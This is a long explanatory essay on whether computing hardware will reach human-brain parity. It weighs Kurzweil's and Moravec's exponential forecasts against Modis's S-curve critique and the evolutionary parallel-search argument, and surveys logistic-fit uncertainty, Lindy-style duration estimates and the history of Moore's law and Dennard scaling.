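# Can engineering catch up with evolution? The S-curve and parallel-search arguments about when machines will match brains

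## The two arguments and what they claim

Calculating machines have become faster and cheaper for more than a century, at a nearly exponential pace for much of that time. Some forecasters use this trend to estimate when machines will match human brains. They estimate how much computing a brain does, then extend the trend to find the year when hardware will reach that amount. They call this match brain parity, the point at which a machine equals a human brain on some stated measure, such as operations per second or range of tasks.

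Critics have answered with two arguments, and a reader can accept either one without the other. The S-curve argument is that today's seemingly exponential growth will slow and level off, perhaps before machines match the brain. The parallel-search argument is that evolution produced brains by trying vast numbers of designs at the same time, whereas engineers can try only a few and therefore should not expect to match the result for a very long time.

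### The forecasts

The best-known forecasts of this kind came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer who worked on speech recognition. Both assumed that exponential growth would continue, with each doubling taking the same amount of time. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a sceptical essay from CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University, gives the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year. The interest increases each year because the balance is larger, but the rate stays the same.

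Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, retells the story of the inventor of chess, who asked an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, and so on, doubling each time. Halfway across the board, the emperor owes about 4 billion grains, the yield of a large field. By the last square he owes about 18 million trillion. Kurzweil counted slightly more than 32 doublings in computer performance between the Second World War and 2001, which put computing at the start of the second half of the board. He also argues that the doubling time has been shrinking, which would make the growth faster than exponential.

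To turn such a trend into a date, a forecaster needs an estimate of the brain's computing power. This is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a computer does per second. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) bases its estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or one movement in an image. A retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, equivalent to a billion instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives an estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second.

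Kurzweil counted connections instead. He estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. An instruction, a "calculation" in Kurzweil's sense and a FLOP are different things, but the difference hardly matters for estimates this rough. The gap between the two totals also matters less than it seems to, because a factor of 200 is fewer than eight doublings.

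Moravec expected cheap enough hardware in the 2020s. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that Kurzweil has repeatedly named 2029 as the year by which an AI will do everything a human can. The first prediction is about hardware, and the second is about what a machine can do with it. Kurzweil calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient", since a machine also needs the right software. Moravec argued that software tends to follow hardware, because AI programs had improved about as fast as researchers' computers. If software doesn't keep up, a machine could match the brain in operations per second and still be far from matching it in range of tasks.

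### The S-curve argument

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned business forecaster, has been arguing against Kurzweil for two decades. His central claim is that "Nothing in nature follows a pure exponential" (*The Singularity Myth*, Modis, 2006). He argues that apparent exponential growth is the early part of an S-curve, which starts out exponential, then slows and levels off.

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, explains S-curve growth with the standard example of rabbits in a fenced field. The speed of growth depends on how much growth has already happened and how much room remains. When a few rabbits live in an empty field, the population doubles at regular intervals but rises slowly in absolute numbers, because there are few rabbits to breed. When the field is crowded, the population hardly rises because there is almost no spare grass. Growth is fastest in between. The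 level at which the curve flattens is its ceiling, and the point at which growth begins to slow is its inflection point. On the logistic curve, the standard form of the S-curve, the inflection point comes at half the ceiling.

As an argument against brain parity, this needs three premises:

1. Exponential growth in computing must stop.
2. It will stop soon.
3. It will stop below the level of the human brain.

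If all three hold, then forecasters who extend the trend to brain level are extending it past its end.

Hardly anyone disputes that growth must stop, but Kurzweil and Modis disagree about when. Kurzweil agrees that each single technology follows an S-curve, and expects a new one to take over whenever an old one levels off. He thinks the physical limits of matter and energy won't begin to constrain growth for a couple of centuries. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, grants that S-curves follow one another but expects slow periods in between. In 2012 he added that a chain of small S-curves sits inside a larger one with its own ceiling.

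Predictions that growth in computing will soon stop have a poor record. Moravec recalls that in the mid-1970s, when a chip held about ten thousand components, experienced engineers published many articles warning that growth was about to end. Chips then improved faster than before. Similar warnings appeared in 1996. The next warning may still be right, but a confident prediction that growth will soon stop needs better support than a list of current engineering problems.

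Modis bases his own timing on a different kind of data, the gaps between major milestones in the history of the universe. In 2012 he fitted an exponential and an S-curve to these gaps. The exponential predicted the next milestone in 2009 and the S-curve predicted it in 2033. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) uses a revised list in which AI is the latest milestone, dated 2023, between the two predictions. Modis now places AI at the end of the period of fastest change and expects the next cluster of milestones around 2050, with less new complexity than AI brought. The choice of milestones is subjective, as he acknowledges. The method also measures how often major milestones occur, so it gives no ceiling for FLOP/s.

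The conclusion depends mostly on the height of the ceiling. Suppose growth in computing is logistic. Machines will never match brains on this trend if the ceiling is even slightly below brain level. With a higher ceiling they will, and surprisingly soon after the date that exponential growth would predict. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling exactly one doubling time later than the exponential it resembled at the start would reach that level, and nine tenths of its ceiling a little more than three doubling times later. If the doubling time is two years, these delays are two years and under seven years.

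Modis argues against the Singularity, Kurzweil's name for a time when technological change becomes so fast that it breaks with all earlier history. He does not argue that computing will stop short of one brain, which is a far more modest target. In 2006 Modis assumed for the sake of argument that Kurzweil's trend would run until 2045, allowed less than a hundredfold growth after that, and arrived at an ultimate computing power of less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s. Kurzweil had forecast 10<sup>50</sup> or more, but even Modis's limit is about 500 million times Kurzweil's figure for one brain. In 2012 Modis again expected computing to fall at least 25 orders of magnitude short of 10<sup>50</sup>, mostly because people would stop wanting more of it, as they stopped wanting faster cars. Both figures are upper limits, so they are compatible with a much lower ceiling.

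Modis comes closest to predicting a low ceiling with a rule of thumb from 2011, that any trend that looks explosive today has room to grow by a further factor of 7 to 10. But the rule gives a new ceiling every time someone applies it. The largest supercomputers of 1998 did a few trillion instructions per second, and ten times that would have fallen short of Moravec's figure for the brain. IBM's Blue Gene, which Kurzweil described in 2001 as due by 2005, was to do 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second. Ten times that is well above Moravec's figure but only half of Kurzweil's. An S-curve argument against brain parity therefore needs an independent reason, physical or economic, for a ceiling at a particular height.

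### The parallel-search argument

Natural selection works on inherited differences between organisms. Some differences help organisms leave more offspring, which inherit them in turn, so over many generations the helpful variants become common while others disappear. Each organism is like a trial of a slightly different design. Natural selection is therefore a parallel search, because a whole population tests many designs at the same time. This search has also been running for a long time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) describes the nervous system as the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

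The argument from this to a late date for brain parity is short:

1. Evolution has tested far more designs than engineers can.
2. The more designs a search tests, the better the designs it finds.

Therefore engineers will match the brain late or never.

The claim about numbers is plausible if each organism counts as a test. The argument depends mostly on whether more testing leads to better designs. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, used simulated evolution to look for sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order, with as few comparisons as possible. Such a search can get stuck at a local maximum, a design that is better than any similar one but not the best possible. Hillis got better results by adding a second population of simulated "parasites" that evolved alongside the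 networks and helped to keep the search from getting stuck. The setup of the search therefore mattered as well as its size. This shows that the number of trials is weak evidence of how good the winning design is. It doesn't show that brains are stuck at a local maximum, because it is a single case, in software, and natural evolution has parasites too.

A long search gives some reason to think that its product beats the alternatives it tried, but much less reason to think that nobody can match it by another route. Engineers also don't have to repeat the search. Kurzweil proposes that they scan brains and copy the design, which took billions of years to evolve but is now available to study. Whether they can do this in practice is a separate question. To conclude that machines will never match brains, a defender of the argument would have to show that brains are close to the limit of what is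 physically possible, or that no shortcut exists. The claim that machines will match brains late is easier to defend, at least for abilities that engineers can reach only by trial and error.

Some scientists expect a late date for a different reason. Steve Potter, a neuroscientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told AI Impacts (2015), a group that studies the future of AI, that the brain is much more complex than Kurzweil appears to believe. He thought it would take more than a hundred years to build a robot butler that could convince people it was human. His judgement is about the brain's complexity and doesn't depend on how many designs evolution tested.

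### Two senses of "parallel"

People also call the brain parallel, but in a different sense. Evolution is parallel because many organisms live, compete and breed at once, whereas in a brain many neurons work at once. Kurzweil uses the word in this second sense when he attributes the brain's power to its "extremely parallel organization". He argues that the brain's 100 trillion connections make up for each one being about ten million times slower than an electronic circuit.

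Testing many designs in parallel and processing information in parallel are independent. Natural selection has tested enormous numbers of grasses in parallel, but grasses have no neurons. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used 256 special chess chips running in parallel, but a small team of engineers built it. So the brain's massive parallelism is no reason to think that engineers cannot match it, since they can build parallel machines too. The parallel-search argument is about the number of designs that evolution tested.

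### Three meanings of "outperform"

Whether engineers have caught up with evolution also depends on which standard we use. A machine may be better than a brain at one measured task, do more with the same energy, or be better at surviving and reproducing, which animals have to do. The energy standard is much harder to meet for a machine that relies on brute force.

Machines have long been ahead on single tasks. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second. Machines lead by even more in arithmetic. According to Moravec's *Rise of the Robots*, a few hundred neurons wired for the purpose could do in milliseconds the sums that take a person minutes. But Potter's *What Can AI Get from Neuroscience?* calls the brain "unsurpassed" at complex, real-time interaction with a changing world, a broader ability that involves many tasks at once.

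Energy is a separate matter because an animal has to find its own fuel. The Institute of Art and Ideas essay *AI needs the constraints of the human brain* notes that under certain conditions evolution produces efficient and economical systems. A computer that runs on grid power is under less pressure to save energy, and its designers may accept a large electricity bill in exchange for speed.

Of these contests, natural selection directly rewards only surviving and reproducing. Modis relies on that contest when he objects that even unlimited computing power would compete only with "our cerebral intelligence". Human bodies also grow, heal, fight disease and reproduce, and he thinks people understand very little about how they do it. This is a fair objection to the idea of machines as a new species, but it has little bearing on a forecast that a computer will do a brain's work while people build,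 power and repair it.

Evolution's long search therefore matters most for tasks that resemble what ancestral animals had to do to survive. Moravec pictured improving computer performance as water slowly flooding a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic and rote memory lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to reach the peaks last, and in 1998 he estimated that this would take about half a century.

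## Why early data do not show where growth will stop

To use the S-curve argument against brain parity, a critic needs to know the level at which growth will stop. The obvious way to estimate it is to fit an S-curve to past growth and see where the curve flattens. This can work once growth has clearly slowed, but it usually fails before then, as the formula for the logistic curve shows.

### The early part of a logistic curve

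The formula is

N(t) = K / (1 + e<sup>−r(t − t₀)</sup>)

N(t) is the size of the growing quantity at time t, such as the number of rabbits in a field. K is the ceiling, and t₀ is the date of the inflection point. The growth rate r sets the early doubling time, which is about 0.69 divided by r. The constant e is about 2.718.

Long before t₀, the power of e is so large that adding 1 to it makes almost no difference. Without the 1, the formula becomes a pure exponential, E(t) = K × e<sup>r(t − t₀)</sup>. Dividing the logistic curve by this matching exponential gives

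N / E = 1 / (1 + e<sup>r(t − t₀)</sup>) = 1 − N/K

The curve therefore falls below the exponential by exactly the fraction N/K. When N is 5% of the ceiling, the gap is 5%, which ordinary measurement error can hide. At the inflection point the gap is 50%, so the curve is one doubling behind the exponential.

Forecasters don't know the matching exponential, so their task is harder than spotting a 5% gap. They have to estimate the growth rate from the same data, and a slightly low estimate can hide a small shortfall. Early data also can't separate the ceiling K from the inflection point t₀. The matching exponential depends on them only through the product K × e<sup>−rt₀</sup>, so a higher ceiling with a later inflection point can produce nearly the same early numbers.

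Suppose two quantities both start at about 1 and double every year at first. One has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other of 1 million.

| Year | Pure exponential | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

The lower curve reaches its inflection point just before year 10, and the higher one just before year 20. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold delays the inflection point by only about ten doublings, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. In year 5 the two curves differ by 3%, so a forecaster with data accurate to 10% cannot tell whether the inflection point is five years away or fifteen.

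### How well fitted curves locate the ceiling

The most encouraging result comes from Modis, the physicist who argues that nothing in nature stays exponential. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994), he and Alain Debecker fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data, varying the measurement error and the share of the curve that the data covered. If the data covered at least half of the curve's range and each point was accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling was uncertain by less than 20%, with 90% confidence.

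Data covering half of the range reach the inflection point. The result is therefore useful when we already know that growth has begun to slow and have good reason to think it is logistic, but it offers no such assurance while the curve still looks exponential.

The estimates get much worse when the data cover less of the curve. In a test in *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022), 22 simulated observations from the first five days of growth were enough to estimate the growth rate but not the ceiling. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) includes a case where the data run from the early to the middle part of the curve. Those data were enough to estimate the ceiling, but the range of values consistent with them was extremely wide.

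Modis (2007) also warns, in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, that fitting programs tend to make the curve flatten as early and as low as the data allow. He bases this on 15,000 to 20,000 fits of his own. Noisier data make the bias worse. To compensate, he usually runs several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, which he says was within the error he would have expected. Because of this bias, a critic who fits a logistic curve to computing data will tend to find a ceiling that is too low.

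A curve can fit past data closely and still predict the final level badly. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* describes logistic fits to French COVID-19 counts from 4 to 20 March 2020. All had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match, yet the extrapolations were highly sensitive to the last data point. Another early fit, in *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information*, predicted that the US curve would flatten between late May and mid-October 2020, with a final total of 1,760,569 cases. The United States eventually reported more than 100 million, most of them in later waves.

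Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, asked whether anyone can forecast the turning point of an epidemic while it is still spreading. They took a standard model, in which people move from susceptible to infected and then to recovered or dead, and added a group for people confined by lockdown. They fitted the model to Spain's daily count of active cases from 1 to 29 March 2020. Spain had closed its schools on 11 March and begun a strict lockdown three days later, so growth was already slowing.

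The model matched the past data well, but its 95% range for the following weeks included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. It gave only a 26% chance that cases would peak at all under the measures then in force. Cases peaked around 18 April, but this does not clearly show that the forecast was wrong, because Spain tightened the lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended.

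More accurate counts would not have solved the problem. When Castro and colleagues generated error-free data from the model and fitted only the growing phase, the range of possible futures was still wide. Adding more days of data did not always narrow it.

They also found that a slowdown doesn't always lead to a peak. In their model, a weak lockdown moves the epidemic from fast exponential growth to slower exponential growth, and during the change the curve bends just as it would on the way to a peak. On a logistic curve, any slowdown means that a ceiling is near, so someone who fits one to a technology that has moved from a two-year to a three-year doubling time may find a ceiling that doesn't exist.

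### Calling the end too early or too late

Solar power is the best-documented case of forecasters repeatedly expecting growth to level off. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation that advises governments, publishes scenarios for the world's energy supply every year. Its main scenario in 2018 showed annual additions of solar capacity falling to 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). By October 2025, the agency expected nearly 600 GW to be added that year, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025).

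The same error recurred for years. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a graph by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares successive IEA scenarios with what happened. The IEA assumed that yearly installations would stay roughly constant at the current level. The next year it raised the starting point to match the new data and made the same assumption. Total capacity reaches its inflection point when yearly additions stop rising, so the agency was in effect repeatedly placing the inflection point in the present.

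The International Energy Agency says its scenarios are not forecasts, according to a critic's paraphrase in pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020). This defence is partly fair, since a scenario that assumes today's policies will be wrong if governments change them. But the agency has also had to raise its explicit forecasts. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*, found that the agency expected 76% more growth in renewable power than it had two years earlier. The agency attributed its latest increase to new policies.

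The IEA is again forecasting that solar will level off. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that the agency expects additions to fall to just over 500 GW in 2026. The IEA may be right this time, because solar growth has to slow eventually and a forecast of a slowdown repeated every year will at some point be correct.

Birth rates are a similar case, except that the trend is downward. In countries where birth rates were falling steadily, United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected the decline to ease, but it continued. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander ranks this example third in a mock hall of fame for premature S-curves. He ranks solar power second and an S-curve that a team from the Wharton business school fitted to AI progress in early 2026 first.

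Alexander collected these cases to make fun of one kind of error, so they can't show whether it is more common than the opposite error, expecting a trend to continue when it is about to stop. Three weeks before Spain's epidemic peaked, the fitted model assigned continued growth almost three times the probability of a peak. Alexander thinks South Korea's birth rate may have stopped falling in 2025, and if so, anyone who extended the old trend past that year was wrong. Anyone who expected the airspeed record to keep climbing past about 3,500 km/h was also wrong, since it has stood there for decades. The failed predictions of an early plateau are a good reason to distrust a ceiling inferred from early data, but they don't show that growth will continue.

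### The "as long again" rule

A forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can still estimate how long growth is likely to last. For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander proposes Lindy's law as a default, which means expecting the trend to last about as long again as it already has. In his example, a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago is quite likely to erupt within the hour, but there is little reason to expect this of one that last erupted 100,000 years ago.

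Most people date the current era of rapid AI progress from 2019, so by May 2026 it had lasted seven years. Under the rule, Alexander's default estimate is about seven more years, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within the next two.

This figure follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. If a seven-year-old trend ends before it is nine, more than 7/9 of its life is already over. The chance of that is 1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or 22%.

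Under a general formula from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, the chance that something lasts at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y) (Caves, 2008, *Predicting future duration from present age*). For a seven-year-old trend to last at least two more years, Y is 2/7, so the chance is 7/9.

We can also reach nearly the same answer without assuming a random moment. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) considers something that has the same chance of ending every year, when we don't know what that chance is. The longer it survives, the more evidence we have that the chance is low, even though the thing has not become sturdier. The mathematician Laplace worked out the simplest version two centuries ago. If every yearly chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start, then after n years of survival the chance that it ends in the next year is 1/(n + 2). A seven-year-old trend would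 therefore have a 20% chance of ending within two years.

Critics who treat AI progress as a complete mystery have no basis for confidence that it is about to stop. Under Gott's formula, a seven-year-old trend has a one in eight chance of ending in the next year. It also has an even chance of ending within seven years, so the formula doesn't guarantee continued growth either.

### How far to trust the rule

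"As long again" can be either the median or the mean of how much longer a trend will last. If it is the median, half of all such trends last longer than that and half end sooner. Ord shows that each version corresponds to a different Pareto distribution, a type of distribution in which a few things last far longer than the rest. The chance that something of age a survives to age b is a/b in the median version and (a/b)² in the mean version, so the two versions can't both be true of the same set of trends.

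Alexander uses both "on average" and "median", but his 22% comes from the median version. The mean version gives a higher figure, 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, because a few very long-lived trends pull up the mean, so a typical trend has less time left than the mean suggests.

The choice of start date matters even more.

| Age of the trend | Chance of an end within two years (median version) | Chance of an end within two years (mean version) |
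|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 75% |
| 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| 9 years | 18% | 33% |
| 100 years | 2% | 4% |

If the trend began in 2017, the other start date Alexander mentions, it is nine years old. Someone who thinks a recent change of method began a new trend might choose two years instead, and someone who sees AI as part of the long growth of computing might choose a century. The rule gives no reason to prefer one of these ages, and the resulting estimates range from 2% to 75%.

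Gott tested his formula on real cases, with apparent success. It gives a 95% range for how much longer something will last, from 1/39 to 39 times its present age. Ord reports that 44 Broadway plays were running on the day Gott's paper appeared in 1993. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within their predicted ranges. Of the 313 world leaders in power on the same day, 94% left office within their predicted ranges, assuming none would stay in power past the age of 100.

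These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The range is very wide, extending from nine days to 39 years for a play that has run for one year. Ord also shows that the rule will be right about half the time for any collection of things, if we apply it at every stage of their lives. If we estimated every year that each person would live for as long again as they already had, half of the estimates would be too high and half too low. They would still be poor estimates, because they imply that a newborn will die almost immediately and that a 60-year-old has even odds of reaching 120.

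Caves argues that the random-moment argument works only when we don't know a thing's age. Once we know its age, the forecast depends on how long things of that kind usually last. To illustrate this, he collected the ages of 24 dogs in 1999. Six were over ten years old, and for each he offered Gott a $1,000 bet, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined. By mid-2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

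Caves concludes that Gott's rule is the best available guide only when we can't identify any time scale for the thing in question. It is hard to claim that we can't for computing or AI, because forecasters know something about construction times, budgets and power supplies. Alexander also prefers to use an understanding of the process where one is available. He reports that forecasters who study AI in detail think companies can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years. He offers Gott's rule as a default for people who reject those forecasters' models and have none of their own.

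A known physical limit should also override the rule. If we can estimate the limit independently, the logistic formula gives an approximate date for the inflection point. It is about log₂(K/N) doubling times away, where K is the limit and N is the present level. If the limit is 1,000 times the present level and the doubling time is two years, the inflection point is about 20 years away. The estimate of the limit need not be precise, because a tenfold error changes the date by only 3.3 doubling times, or less than seven years in this example.

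## Computing hardware as a succession of S-curves

Kurzweil expects a new computing technology to take over whenever an old one levels off. If he is right, the best available computers can keep improving exponentially even though each technology, such as vacuum tubes, has its own limit.

### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

Suppose each generation of hardware follows a logistic curve that doubles every year at first. Each curve has ten times the ceiling of the one before and reaches its inflection point ten years later. The first curve has a ceiling of 10 and an inflection point in year 5. Buyers always choose the best generation on sale.

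Each curve is then a copy of the previous one, ten times as high and ten years later. The best performance in any year is therefore ten times what it was a decade before, so it doubles about every three years on average. Growth slows for about four years around each changeover, but over several decades it looks exponential.

The table compares this case with two others. In one, the third generation and all later ones arrive ten years late. In the other, the third generation never arrives.

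| Year | All on time | Third generation ten years late | Third generation never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 20 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| 25 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 970 | 100 | 100 |
| 35 | 5,000 | 500 | 100 |
| 40 | 9,700 | 970 | 100 |

A single ten-year delay leaves performance at a tenth of the old trend from then on. In year 20, nobody could tell from the best machines' performance which of the three cases applied. They could tell from the third generation's performance, which would be 30 if it were on time, about a third of the level of the machines on sale, but only 0.03 if it were ten years late. Forecasters should therefore look at technologies that are still worse than the current one but improving quickly.

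In 2012 Modis estimated that the slow periods between S-curves last about as long as the fast ones, and predicted a lull of about 20 years in microchips, ending around 2030. A lull that long would mean the next generation has barely started to grow by the time the old one finishes.

### From relays to integrated circuits

Kurzweil's series begins with the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, followed by computers built from relays. A relay is a switch in which an electromagnet moves a metal contact, so its speed depends on how fast the contact can move. A vacuum tube switches a current by controlling a stream of electrons inside an airless glass tube. With no moving parts, it is far faster than a relay, but it runs hot and burns out. A transistor does the same job in a small piece of solid material. An integrated circuit, or chip, holds many transistors and their wiring on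 one piece of silicon.

Kurzweil plotted the speed per dollar of 49 machines from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The doubling time shortened even though the technology changed several times, which suggests there were no decades-long lulls. One reason is that replacement technologies were ready early. Physicists made the first transistor in 1947, when vacuum-tube computers were only a few years old, and the first integrated circuits followed about eleven years later.

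Kurzweil counts four changeovers, all successful. Laplace's rule, applied to changeovers instead of years, gives a five in six chance that the next will succeed too. That is probably too high, since people study computing as a model of technological progress because it kept growing. The count also depends on what we call a generation. Engineers have built computers from integrated circuits since the 1960s, so most of the later growth happened within a single generation on Kurzweil's list.

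### Moore's law

Moore's law describes growth within that generation. It began with a 1965 observation about manufacturing costs by Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel. The cost per component is high on a chip with few components, because few parts share the fixed cost of making it, and on a chip with too many, because it is likely to have a defect. The cost is lowest in between, and Moore observed that the number of components at this point was doubling every year.

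Tuomi recounts in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that in 1975 Moore attributed this growth to three sources. Chips had become about 20 times larger and components 32 times denser. Moore attributed the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", such as better layouts, and thought that this source was nearly exhausted. He therefore predicted a doubling every two years from about 1980, this time for the most complex chips. Losing this source of growth lengthened the doubling time but did not cause a plateau.

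The popular version of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months, came from a colleague of Moore's at Intel who was estimating speed. In 2002, Tuomi argued that the law "never was valid" in its common forms. He found that the number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, then about every 33 months, and only every 54 months across several Pentium families of the 1990s.

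This is strong evidence against a smooth curve, but weaker evidence against exponential growth. Intel's first processor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, by the company's count, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, an average doubling time of almost exactly two years. In 1997 the Pentium II had less than half the transistors that a two-year doubling would have given it, but by 2000 the Pentium 4 had closed most of the gap. Much of the catching up came from putting memory, which packs transistors more densely, on the same chip as the processor. Someone fitting an S-curve in 1997 could easily have mistaken the slowdown for the approach to a ceiling.

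### Dennard scaling and the end of faster clocks

For about 30 years, smaller transistors were also faster ones. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and colleagues explained in 1974 how to shrink them without overheating the chip. Suppose engineers reduce every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, to 0.7 of the old value. Four things follow:

- Each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip.
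- Each can switch about 1.4 times as fast.
- Each uses half the power. Power is proportional to capacitance (the charge a transistor stores per volt) times voltage squared times switching speed, or 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, which is about a half.
- Twice as many transistors at half the power each give off the same total heat.

Under Dennard scaling, processor clock speeds rose from about 5 million ticks per second in 1981 to about 2 billion in 2000. The clock is the signal that sets the pace of a processor's steps.

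The scheme failed because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor that switches at a very low voltage leaks current even when it is off, and in very small devices electrons also tunnel through the insulating layers. Both effects produce heat that Dennard's rules left out. Once the voltage stopped falling, faster clocks made chips hotter, and cooling them became too expensive. By the mid-2000s clock speeds had levelled off at around 3.5 billion ticks per second.

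The number of transistors kept rising, so manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. This helps only if the work can be divided. If a fraction p of a job has to run in sequence, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from n cores as

speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

If 10% of a job is sequential, adding cores can never make it run more than ten times as fast. With 1,000 cores, the speed-up is 9.9.

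Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size, but many users with more cores choose a bigger job instead. If the sequential part stays the same while the rest grows with the number of cores, the work done in a given time rises by a factor of p + (1 − p)n (Gustafson's law), which is about 900 for 1,000 cores. This law fits tasks that repeat the same operations on large amounts of data, such as drawing images or training neural networks. Parallel chips therefore kept performance growing for these tasks, while programs that must run step by step gained much less.

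In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would replace flat chips. He was right that growth would outlast the method then driving it. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers, but most of the gain in AI hardware has come from parallel and specialised silicon.

### Chips, systems and markets

Few technologies offer this much room for improvement. A car that went 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol would be only about six doublings better than an efficient ordinary one, but no known engineering could achieve that. Computing is unusual because its output is a number of steps and its machines consist of huge numbers of nearly identical parts. Doubling the number of parts can double the number of steps, and engineers can fit in twice as many parts by making them smaller.

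Better chips are not enough to keep computers improving. A fast processor sits idle if memory, communication or cooling can't keep up, so engineers have to remove a series of bottlenecks, often with help from other industries. Between 1946 and 2009 they did this well enough that both the speed of computers and the number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.6 years.

The market also has to grow, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years and a manufacturer needs ever larger sales to pay for the next one. Sales of any one product follow an S-curve, speeding up as buyers influence others and slowing when few non-buyers are left. Computer companies have kept sales growing by moving to new products and new groups of customers before the old market is full.

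Mollick (2006) describes how Moore's law also influences progress by serving as a production target. Companies plan to meet the predicted pace, and their success then seems to confirm the law. Tuomi doubts that the law drove progress and emphasises unusual economic conditions. Chip makers sold general-purpose processors, which left much of the difficult and expensive design work to software developers. For decades they could also sell almost any improvement they made. On either account, growth depends not only on physics but also on customers and investors, and it can stop when they lose interest.

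### Successors that come late or never

Aviation has already gone through a succession of S-curves. According to Astral Codex Ten, the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, before it stopped rising. The record for a crewed jet dates from 1976, when an American SR-71 spy plane reached 3,530 km/h.

This ceiling was set by cost and low demand, not physics. A faster jet would have been very expensive and few customers wanted one, so nobody built the next generation. Higher speeds were physically possible, since the X-15, a crewed rocket plane, had flown about twice as fast in 1967. A chart of aircraft speed drawn in 1976 would have shown a succession of S-curves about as convincing as the one in computing.

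Many technologies also improve much less smoothly than in the worked example. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) compared nine models on 25 technologies in six markets, using 804 yearly observations. Their own model, in which performance alternates between jumps and flat periods, predicted better than traditional methods, including the usual S-curves. Moore's law did not hold for every technology, even within a single market. Some rival technologies overtake each other several times and others never do, whereas the simple picture of succession assumes that they change places once.

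Irregular steps undermine Kurzweil's claim that a new generation takes over on schedule, but they also make a flat stretch poor evidence of a ceiling. Sood and colleagues found that technologies with long waits tend to make large jumps afterwards.

### The rising cost of each doubling

Kurzweil explains the steady arrival of new generations by feedback: engineers use today's computers to design better ones. In his model, computing power per dollar V is proportional to W, the stock of knowledge about how to build computers, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. Writing a and b for the two constants,

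V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW

This gives exponential growth at rate ab. Kurzweil then adds spending on computing, N, which multiplies the rate at which people learn. The growth rate becomes abN, so it rises with spending.

The history of chip research is evidence against Kurzweil's model. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They count researchers, whereas Kurzweil's N is spending, but in his model a large increase in resources should have sped up growth. Instead, the industry needed the increase to maintain the same pace, even though its researchers had far better computers.

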